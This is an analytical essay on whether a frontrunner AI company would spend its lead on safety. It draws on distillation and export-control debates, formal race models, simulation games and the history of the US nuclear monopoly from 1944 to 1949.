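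Followers can also copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't benefit from following the Americans. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the leading American companies' computing power, about 16 times that of the Chinese, should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts that lead by about half. Anthropic reported that one distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. ChinaTalk says followers also save money on specialized training data, which often costs far less a few months after the leaders first buy it.

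Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to make distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the useful data that distillers get by 90 to 99%. But it expects attackers to find ways around the new defenses, and a model that writes software still shows its users the code.

Better defenses against distillation would still leave the danger of theft. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much or all of it overnight by theft or distillation. He notes that companies are not on track to protect their models against a foreign government. He concludes that a slower pace would give them time to improve their security, which would make the lead more real.

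A pause does the most good shortly before AI systems become dangerous, but even a secure lead may not last until then, and a company can't save its lead for later. If dangerous systems are two years away and the top model keeps changing every seven weeks, it will change about 15 more times before they arrive. A leading company that expects this may decide that pausing now wastes its lead, and later it may have no lead to use. A lead that comes from owning more chips probably lasts longer than one that comes from a single good model.

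### How recursive self-improvement raises the price of waiting

Suppose AI systems triple the speed of research once a company's models reach a certain level, and the leader gets there three months before its rival. In those three months, the leader does research that would previously have taken nine. When the rival reaches the same level, it speeds up too and is still three months behind in calendar time, but the gap between their systems is now three times as large. If the leader then pauses for three months, it gives up nine months' worth of progress at the old pace.

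A leader who expects this has a strong reason to go first and pause later, if at all. It also has reason to fear falling to second, because a rival three months ahead could become much more powerful before the leader could respond. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

In November he proposed a partial remedy. According to Freedom Bunker, he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one. Anthropic has committed itself to only 14 days. Its rivals have an understandable reason not to volunteer for a longer wait, since Anthropic needed only 47 to 84 days to match or nearly match OpenAI's recent models. A company could still do some research during the wait, but if it adopted a 90-day rule alone, it would risk losing first place before the wait ended.

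### Investors, customers and staff

A paused company keeps paying for chips and staff while its customers can switch to a better model elsewhere. Google released four new models between mid-October and mid-November 2026, while Anthropic was delaying its own. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading in a listing that raised $81.3 billion. Investors presumably bought shares because they expected Anthropic to grow quickly.

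Researchers who want to build the next model can leave for a company that is building it. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, has offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Amodei thinks competition for staff can also reward caution. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become more interested in that practice. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. These are his claims about his own company. Copying a rival's safety practice is also a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work for three months, so the recruiting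 effect is weak evidence about pauses.

### The case that safety costs little

Alexander's essay argues that safety rules are far too small a burden to lose America the race. He starts with the United States' advantage in computing power, which was about ten times China's, and estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years. He then adds up what the proposed laws would require of companies, which is mostly to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether models could help cause a catastrophe.

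Two nonprofits already do similar testing on a combined budget of about $20 million a year. Alexander assumes a company would need $25 million. He expects the next big training run to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost to about 1%. He allows another 1% for stricter rules later. The combined 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage to roughly 9.8-fold.

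That is a loss of only three to six days, if ten times the computing power is worth one to two years and each doubling is worth the same amount of time. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, the loss is one or two months.

Alexander's calculation is convincing for the laws he has in mind, but it is of little use for judging a leader who pauses to do alignment research, because each month of pause shortens the lead by a month. Anthropic's six-week delay was about seven to 13 times as long as the total loss of lead he estimates. He also measures the lead in computing power, but Chinese models are closer than a comparison of chips would suggest because their makers copy the leaders.

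Parrack goes further and argues that the United States could slow its research as well as test more. He estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could then match the Chinese pace with less than a third of its chips, and it would keep its lead while its advantage in chips lasted.

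He adds that haste has already set OpenAI back by weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Releasing models later may shrink the lead over China even less. ChinaTalk suggests that if copying American models saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the gap may hardly change, because Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy.

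These are good reasons for the American government not to panic, but much weaker ones for the chief executive of the leading American company. The company's nearest rivals are also American, are at most three months behind, and have a similar number of chips. If it uses less than a third of its chips for research, it falls behind them.

### Lengthening the lead with export controls

Amodei hoped that export controls on advanced chips would leave more time for safety, and his company, Anthropic, wants the government to close the loopholes in them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese companies have stayed close partly by smuggling chips and renting them in foreign data centers, and partly by distillation. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against all three. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker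 Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was again urging tighter controls.

Alexander also thinks export controls on chips matter far more than safety rules. He cites IFP projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling advanced chips to China openly would cut the advantage to about two times.

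Anthropic says a close race puts pressure on companies to release models without proper safety measures and makes governments reluctant to regulate. This seems right, and it is a reason to want a longer lead. In the example above, though, export controls affect only the nine-month lead. They could extend it to 18 months, but the leader would still have three months before its domestic rival caught up. The extra months are useful only if the American companies slow down together.

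There is also no agreement on how long a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes people in Washington who wanted tighter controls so that America would feel safe slowing down. She asked them how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the insecurity is mostly psychological. Americans worry about China's engineers, data and electricity, for example, although extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. If she is right, a longer lead won't make the United States more willing to pause, because people will always be able to argue for getting further ahead first.

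### Whether controls spur the rival

Critics of export controls say the controls encourage China to make its own chips and use its existing ones more efficiently. Anthropic replies that China launched its big chip programs years before the controls began and that its chipmakers are still far behind. It also argues that better algorithms can't replace chips for long, because researchers need computing power to find them. Alexander similarly thinks China would take American chips and keep developing its own, as he says it has always done with foreign technology. He also thinks Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones.

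These replies deal well with the claim that the controls have already backfired, but less well with what China would do if it fell much further behind. Alexander mentions the worry that a very large American lead would make chip independence China's first priority; he thinks it is now about fifth. He finds this argument too clever, and points out that anyone who wants to keep the lead small to avoid alarming China can't also oppose safety rules on the grounds that the rules would shrink it. That is a fair point against his opponents, but it doesn't show that the worry is wrong.

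Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might bargain, and Anthropic expects talks on AI safety to go best when America is well ahead. China might also race harder, or try to steal what it can't build. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, each government holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. If China believes America is trying to keep it permanently behind, it has little reason to expect American restraint.

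The effect of export controls on the race depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Alexander thinks China will probably solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. If AI becomes dangerous before then, the controls lengthen the US lead when it is most useful, and any extra Chinese effort they provoke comes too late to matter much. If it becomes dangerous later, the United States could face a rival that has its own chip industry and still resents the controls.

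## What formal models and simulated races predict

A leader that fears losing its place still has to decide how much caution it can afford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced that decision to a short piece of mathematics, and many later models of AI races build on it. They imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, with four quantities that matter:

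- **Capability (*c*)** is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety (*s*)** is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- **The chance of disaster** is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

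### What the leader chooses

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as possible, because its payoff is *s*. But if it takes too many precautions, the second team can win by taking fewer.

To win, the follower has to set its safety just below *s* − Δ. It then wins an AI that succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success, or *s*(1 − *e*). The follower stays put as long as

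*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. A follower might threaten to take even fewer precautions than this, but if it carried out the threat it would be worse off than if it had lost, so the leader can ignore it.

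| Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the first row, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, so winning is worth 0.2 to it. Losing is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower has no reason to cut corners.

At enmity 1, the leader's precautions lower its score by exactly its lead, to the level the follower could reach with no precautions. If its score fell any lower, the leader would lose. At enmity 0.5, its precautions lower its score by twice its lead. The follower could then overtake it but would rather lose to a fairly careful rival than win with a dangerous AI.

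In this model, the frontrunner spends its whole lead on safety, and sometimes more than that. But a short lead adds very little safety. In the third row, the chance of disaster is 80% even though the leader does everything it can.

### Whose fear matters

The formula includes only the follower's enmity. How much the leader minds losing doesn't affect the result, because it prefers winning in any case. This has an odd consequence when a leader has two rivals that mind losing to different degrees, a case that Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't work out.

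Suppose full precautions would take 12 months, so each month of lead counts as 1/12. The company that is three months ahead of a domestic rival and nine months ahead of a foreign one then has leads of 0.25 and 0.75. If the domestic rival has an enmity of 0.25 and the foreign one has an enmity of 1, the domestic rival allows the leader full safety but the foreign one allows only 0.75, so the foreign rival limits the leader even though it is three times as far behind. If the domestic rival also had an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level could be only 0.25.

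By the same reasoning, a leader with a short lead could take twice the precautions, up to the limit, if followers minded losing half as much. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing this enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A promise to share the winner's profits, the idea behind *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), could also reduce enmity between companies.

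The formula assumes that everyone believes in the danger and measures it correctly. If the follower thinks precautions are pointless and that any AI it built would succeed, it will never take any, and the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead without falling behind. At enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A leader that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to take precautions, however far ahead it is. The model also treats lost speed as the only downside of safety, leaving out the investors, customers and staff who make a real pause expensive.

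### When teams can't see each other

Armstrong and colleagues also find that if no team knows even its own capability, all teams choose the same safety level. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how widely capabilities vary, but it makes the team's AI more dangerous if it wins. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible capability.

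If each team knows its own capability but not the others', stronger teams take more precautions than weaker ones. With two teams and enmity 1, each team's safety is half its capability.

A leader in this position can't deliberately spend its lead, because it doesn't know how large the lead is. Suppose its capability is 0.9, so it chooses a safety level of 0.45. If the rival's capability is 0.2, the leader could have chosen 0.7 and still won, so it leaves some of its lead unused. If the rival's capability is 0.8, the leader would have chosen only 0.1 had it known, so in this case its ignorance makes everyone safer.

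The formulas give these average chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. Teams that know nothing take the most precautions because they can't tell when a race is close. AI companies can hardly return to that state, since they know their own models and can test one another's. For them, the useful comparison is between the last two columns, where more information is sometimes safer.

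In *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that the effect of learning about a rival depends on the gap between the two states. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety drastically. Public information is usually less risky than private information, except in very decisive races, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong's race is as decisive as possible because the highest score always wins.

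Nobody knows how much more the winner of the real AI race would get than the runner-up. Published benchmark scores that reveal a close race may make it more dangerous if the first company to build superintelligence gets everything, but they probably help if second place is worth nearly as much as first. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that overestimating a rival can lead a state to put too much into capability and too little into safety.

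### Patent races and the follower who gives up

Economists had asked a similar question about companies racing for a patent. Does the company in front ease off or work harder?

In 1983 Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed that even a tiny head start can decide a patent race. If the follower can't leapfrog the leader, it gives up at once, because it knows the leader can match any effort it makes and still arrive first. The leader can then go at its own pace. The race continues if the follower can jump ahead with a lucky discovery, or can speed up for a while before the leader notices.

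Later models gave luck a larger role. In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro found much the same that year in a model of a two-stage race, where both companies step up their efforts if the follower catches up.

As its lead grows, a leader in these models does less research than it would in a tie, but still more than the follower. Whether it is ever free of competition depends on whether followers can leapfrog it, and in AI they can do that by copying, stealing, or finding a better method.

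Models of patent races also don't include disasters. A company that eases off in these models does so to save money and has no reason to use the time for safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) keeps the idea that a large gap can discourage a follower and adds the possibility that either side causes a catastrophe that harms both.

### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

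In one model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. In every period, a state decides whether to use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. A state that uses it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands well enough to use more safely.

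A state at level 2 with a rival at level 1 is therefore in the position this debate is about, because it is ahead and can wait.

Whether the lead makes the world safer depends mostly on the follower. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too poor to give it much chance, the follower waits until it has caught up before using the technology. The leader either waits or uses the weaker version. The lead is then safer than a tie, which agrees with Armstrong's result.

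If enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to win with, the result reverses. The follower is too far behind to win safely but could still win by taking risks. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a better-understood version of the technology, at lower risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that capable but frustrated followers are dangerous and may push the leader into taking more risks too.

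Here the leader may hurry to win because a disaster caused by the follower would hurt it too, a motive that Armstrong's model doesn't include. A careful leader could then skip its own precautions for what it sees as safety reasons. American executives who say they have to beat a reckless rival make a similar argument, though they also have an interest in making it.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about the follower. In Armstrong's model, the follower knows the leader's capability and is certain to lose unless it takes fewer precautions than the leader, so the leader sets a safety level that makes undercutting not worthwhile. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower with inferior technology can still win by luck, so the leader can't be sure of deterring it. The real race looks more like the second model in this respect.

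Stafford and colleagues also identify when a leader will wait. At an enmity of 0.3, and with the other numbers they chose for their illustration, it depends on the risk that a state runs when it uses its most powerful version:

- Below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version they have, whatever their positions.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the follower holds back while it is behind. The leader uses a weaker version.
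- Above about 20%, the leader waits as well.

In the last case, the leader waits partly because it expects both states to be cautious if the follower catches up, which makes losing the lead less harmful to it. At an enmity of 0.6, the leader never waits entirely and keeps using the weaker version even at the highest level of risk considered. These results assume that the states settle on the least dangerous of their possible strategies, which real governments may not manage.

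These thresholds imply that some safety progress can be harmful. Suppose a leader uses its lead to cut the risk of its best system from 22% to 15%. In the example with low enmity, both states now find the system safe enough to use, and the chance of a disaster rises. If the leader cut the risk to 1%, the chance of a disaster would fall. Stafford and colleagues find that smaller improvements are enough to lower it when enmity is high, because the states are already more willing to use the technology.

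This is another way partial progress on alignment can do harm. In the same model, using export controls to lengthen a lead moderately might turn a patient rival into a frustrated one, while lengthening it much more might persuade the rival to give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify widening or narrowing the gap, and think reducing enmity may be better.

They also expect that in a race that ends when one side gives up, corner-cutting would be worst just before that happens, because a little extra speed helps most then. They leave the proof to later work. If they are right, a leader could push hardest just as its lead is about to become secure.

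### Newer models with a frontrunner

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing and a moratorium. Racing lowers a player's safety level from 1 to 0.85 and raises its chance of winning. The outcome depends partly on chance, so the frontrunner can lose.

To see how a lead affects such a game, suppose the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning if both sides pause. With a moderate amount of uncertainty, its chance rises to 88% if it races alone and falls to 50% if only the laggard races. Suppose also that any race carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Let *W* be the winner's advantage, so the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*.

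If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner prefers to pause too unless *W* is above about 0.9. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard prefers to race once *W* is above about 0.5. So at *W* = 0.7, the frontrunner would keep to a joint moratorium if the laggard did, but the laggard would break it, and the frontrunner would then race as well.

If a longer lead gives the frontrunner a 95% chance of winning when both pause, it never wants to race while the laggard pauses. The laggard is tempted to cheat only when *W* is above about 0.73, because it would probably lose anyway. On these assumptions, a longer lead makes a moratorium easier for both sides to keep. The frontrunner isn't the main obstacle, and its willingness to stop depends on whether it can see what the laggard is doing.

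Other recent models are less informative about frontrunners. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the two players are identical, so neither has a lead to spend. Both also learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so neither can choose to put more effort into it. A model like this can explain why equal rivals might race into a danger they both see, but it doesn't cover a frontrunner's choices.

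*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in doom. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

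In this model, companies see the danger and continue anyway, because each would do worse if it slowed down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that mergers, regulation of resources and ways of making binding commitments can help in some circumstances. These remedies change the race itself and don't depend on the leader's goodwill.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, draft) comes closest to the original claim. In its model, a leader with a large enough advantage can choose the level of safety that is best for society and still win. Trust between the teams also helps. Armstrong found the same result in a different setting, where a lead larger than the enmity between teams gave full safety.

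In nearly all of these models, a long lead lets the leader take precautions without falling behind. The models differ on whether the follower would interfere. None of them shows how many months of lead would be enough, because capability and safety have no natural units and the answer depends on how long full precautions would take.

### An experiment with paid players

In formal models, people are assumed to work out their best choice and make it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people actually do. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Participants competed in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology.

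In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more points immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. The player in front at the end won 100 points, far more than the one to two points a player usually earned in a round.

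The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher the chance of a setback that wiped out a winner's earnings. The risk rose in proportion to the number of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always chose Unsafe.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a person's general appetite for risk didn't predict what they chose. The interesting results come from analyses the researchers did afterwards, and those results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

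Players copied each other. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, which is the closest thing to experimental evidence that leaders slow down.

This evidence is weak. The effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice. The effect also seems to disappear for players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe. For them, being further ahead went with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again.

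The second pattern matters because a player in this game can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so the leaders were the people who had taken more risks. On average, the winners also chose Unsafe more than the losers. The same selection may happen to some extent in AI. If companies get to the front by moving fast, the frontrunner will tend to be a company that likes moving fast, and a model that assigns the lead to a random team will overestimate the frontrunner's caution.

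The setback also struck only players who won or tied, so a player who was going to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. With misaligned AI, a follower's disaster could kill its own staff and the leader's. People might behave more carefully if they shared the risk, or they might leave the caution to someone else. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the study's limits.

### Games with governments and companies

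Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about possible AI futures. Players face conflicts between corporate and national interests, make and break international agreements, and deal with crises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

In those games, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the teams almost always had the option. Agreements to slow down were rare, and the players often broke them.

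This is the most direct test of the claim in any simulation, and the result went against it, with no leader pausing in any of the 43 games. The games aren't a random sample of real races. If they were, the result would make it unlikely that leaders pause in more than about 7% of races. But the same small group of people designed and ran all the games, so if the rules or the mood of the room reward winning, that bias affects every game.

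Games may exaggerate recklessness. Players don't suffer the catastrophes they cause, and many people would rather see a dramatic ending than play cautiously. In a game with a set length, a team that pauses may also run out of time, a limit real companies don't face.

Other differences between the game and a real race suggest that real leaders would be less likely to wait than the players are. Nobody in the game has shareholders, a personal fortune at stake, or a thousand engineers who want to ship. The players also hear more about AI risk in a few hours than many ministers and board members hear in a year. If the players still don't wait, it is hard to be confident that busier people with more to gain will.

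Games are good at showing how a plan goes wrong. Players find reasons to deploy that a mathematical model leaves out. They suspect a rival of cheating, believe their own system is safe enough, or put off the decision until a crisis forces them to decide. The facilitators report that cybersecurity was critical in many games, which suggests that players with a lead often had to worry about someone stealing it. The leader in Armstrong's model doesn't face this risk, because its lead is a fixed number that everyone can see.

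We can't learn from a game how often a real leader would pause, however many times the game is repeated, because the players know that nothing will happen to them. A better test would put actual executives and officials in the roles, vary the length of the lead between sessions, and record whether teams with longer leads waited more. In the experiment with paid players, as in the games, the leads came from the players' own choices. Until someone assigns leads at random, neither kind of study can separate the effect of being ahead from the character of the people who get ahead.

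## What the United States did with its nuclear lead, 1944 to 1949

The United States built the first atomic bomb and twice had time to spare. In late 1944, American intelligence found that Germany, the rival that had prompted the race, was nowhere near a bomb. Then, from August 1945 until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949, no other country had one. Unlike players in a simulated race, American leaders faced the real consequences of their decisions.

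### The race with Germany ends

Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, the program in which the United States, Britain and Canada built the first atomic bombs. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not accept this as final while any doubt remained. By June 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense.

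In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, the Allies took Strasbourg. The Alsos mission, a team that followed the armies to look for German atomic research, found documents there that its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, called irrefutable. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he wrote that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research.

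Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today) that the project's tempo "continued undiminished" even after Hitler's defeat. He blamed this largely on inertia, since the scientists had come so far that they wanted to see the result. Some also hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan.

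By then the project's leaders had other uses in mind for the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed two months before Strasbourg that they might use it against Japan, according to *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In April 1945 Groves claimed, in a memo that Makhijani quotes, that the target "was always expected to be Japan". That month he also argued, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

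The winter of 1944–45 is a poor test of whether a leader would pause for safety. Japan had no bomb, so the Americans did not fear losing a race to it, but they were still at war. Each month of delay postponed the use of a weapon they hoped would end the fighting.

### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed because he feared Germany would get the bomb first. When he learned at the end of the year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

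Joseph Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined the Manhattan Project because of Germany didn't quit too. The most common reason they gave him was curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

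None of these reasons depends on how close the rival is. A scientist who is curious whether the bomb will work, for example, will be just as curious with a ten-year lead as with a ten-day one.

Officials also kept Rotblat's example from spreading. According to emails of his that The New York Review of Books described after his death, they threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he wanted to be closer to his family. Security officers had also compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, though their chief conceded that it was worthless. A few more scientists might have left if they had heard his reasons, but the answers he collected suggest that most would have stayed.

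### Forecasts of how long the monopoly would last

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. The table gives the main ones.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science | A lead of no more than 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | 20 years | 1965 |
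| September 1945 | Groves | 7–10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15–20 years if the Soviets worked in secret | 1960–65 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts, then under its predecessor | A date range | 1950–53 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest | Mid-1953 most likely |
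| August 24, 1949 | CIA | No change | Mid-1953 most likely |

Bush and Conant were the closest. Their estimate of three or four years was almost exactly right if counted from the first American bomb instead of the date of their memo. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that forecasters rarely specified what they were predicting, so "five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. He also notes that the estimate stayed at five years as time passed.

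Gordin also found that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Groves knew that his organization controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he was right that the shortage would slow the Soviets. But he underrated how much Stalin would take from a ruined civilian economy for the bomb, and he seems to have ignored the Soviet spies inside his own project.

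*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became more precise and less accurate. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Only a nuclear program could need so much calcium of that purity, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the CIA's analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed too little uranium ore for a program of that size. Five days before the Soviet test, they repeated their forecast that it would happen in mid-1953.

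In Washington, the officials who expected a long nuclear monopoly were the least willing to give any of it up. Groves thought the bomb would bring a lasting military and diplomatic advantage, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American bomb, according to War on the Rocks. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to press ahead as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Bush and Conant expected a short lead and wanted to trade it for international control before it ran out. This is the opposite of what we should expect if Bostrom and Aschenbrenner are right that a long lead gives a leader slack, since a leader that overestimates its lead should then be more willing to spend it.

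There were only a handful of these people, and some may have chosen the forecast that suited their policy. Gordin found this in the armed forces. The Air Force, whose planes carried the bomb, expected the Soviets to get one soon, but the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected them to take longer. A frontrunner's estimate of its own lead could be biased in the same way.

### What the United States did with the time

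The United States built very few bombs in the first two and a half years. The warhead figures below come from the Department of Energy (1993), which declassified them.

| Year | Warheads in stock | Built that year | Test explosions | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 1 (Trinity) | Scientists start to leave Los Alamos |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 2 (Crossroads) | One of three plutonium reactors shuts down |
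| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | A civilian agency takes over |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 3 (Sandstone) | The idle reactor restarts |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 0 | Assembly-line production starts |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, from six in 1945 to 235 in 1949. The department's figures are probably better because they are the government's own count. In both sets, most of the stockpile dates from 1948 and 1949, and some of the 1949 warheads came after the Soviet test.

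After the war, Groves tried to "hold the line", as the Department of Energy puts it, by keeping the plants and their staff in good order until a civilian commission took over. He shut one uranium plant in September 1945 and put part of another on standby, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He gave up little, because an improved third plant could now do their share of the work. He also closed one of the two units that extracted plutonium at Hanford, the Washington state site whose reactors made it.

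Many of the best scientists at Los Alamos had come for the war and went back to their universities when it ended. The director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, did the same in October 1945. His successor, Norris Bradbury, had to keep the laboratory going while Congress argued about who should run atomic energy.

Radiation made the graphite in Hanford's reactors swell, which bent the tubes that carried the uranium fuel and cooling water. Engineers feared that the reactors would wear out within a few years. In March 1946 they shut down the oldest one, the B Reactor, to keep it in reserve, and ran the other two at lower power. They restarted the B Reactor in June 1948.

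The first tests after the war, Operation Crossroads, did little to improve the bomb. In July 1946 the military exploded two Nagasaki-type bombs at Bikini Atoll to see what they would do to ships. The second, which went off underwater, left so much radioactive material on the target ships that crews couldn't clean most of them, and the military cancelled a planned third test.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency, took over in January 1947. In April its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman how few bombs the country had and that none was assembled and ready to use.

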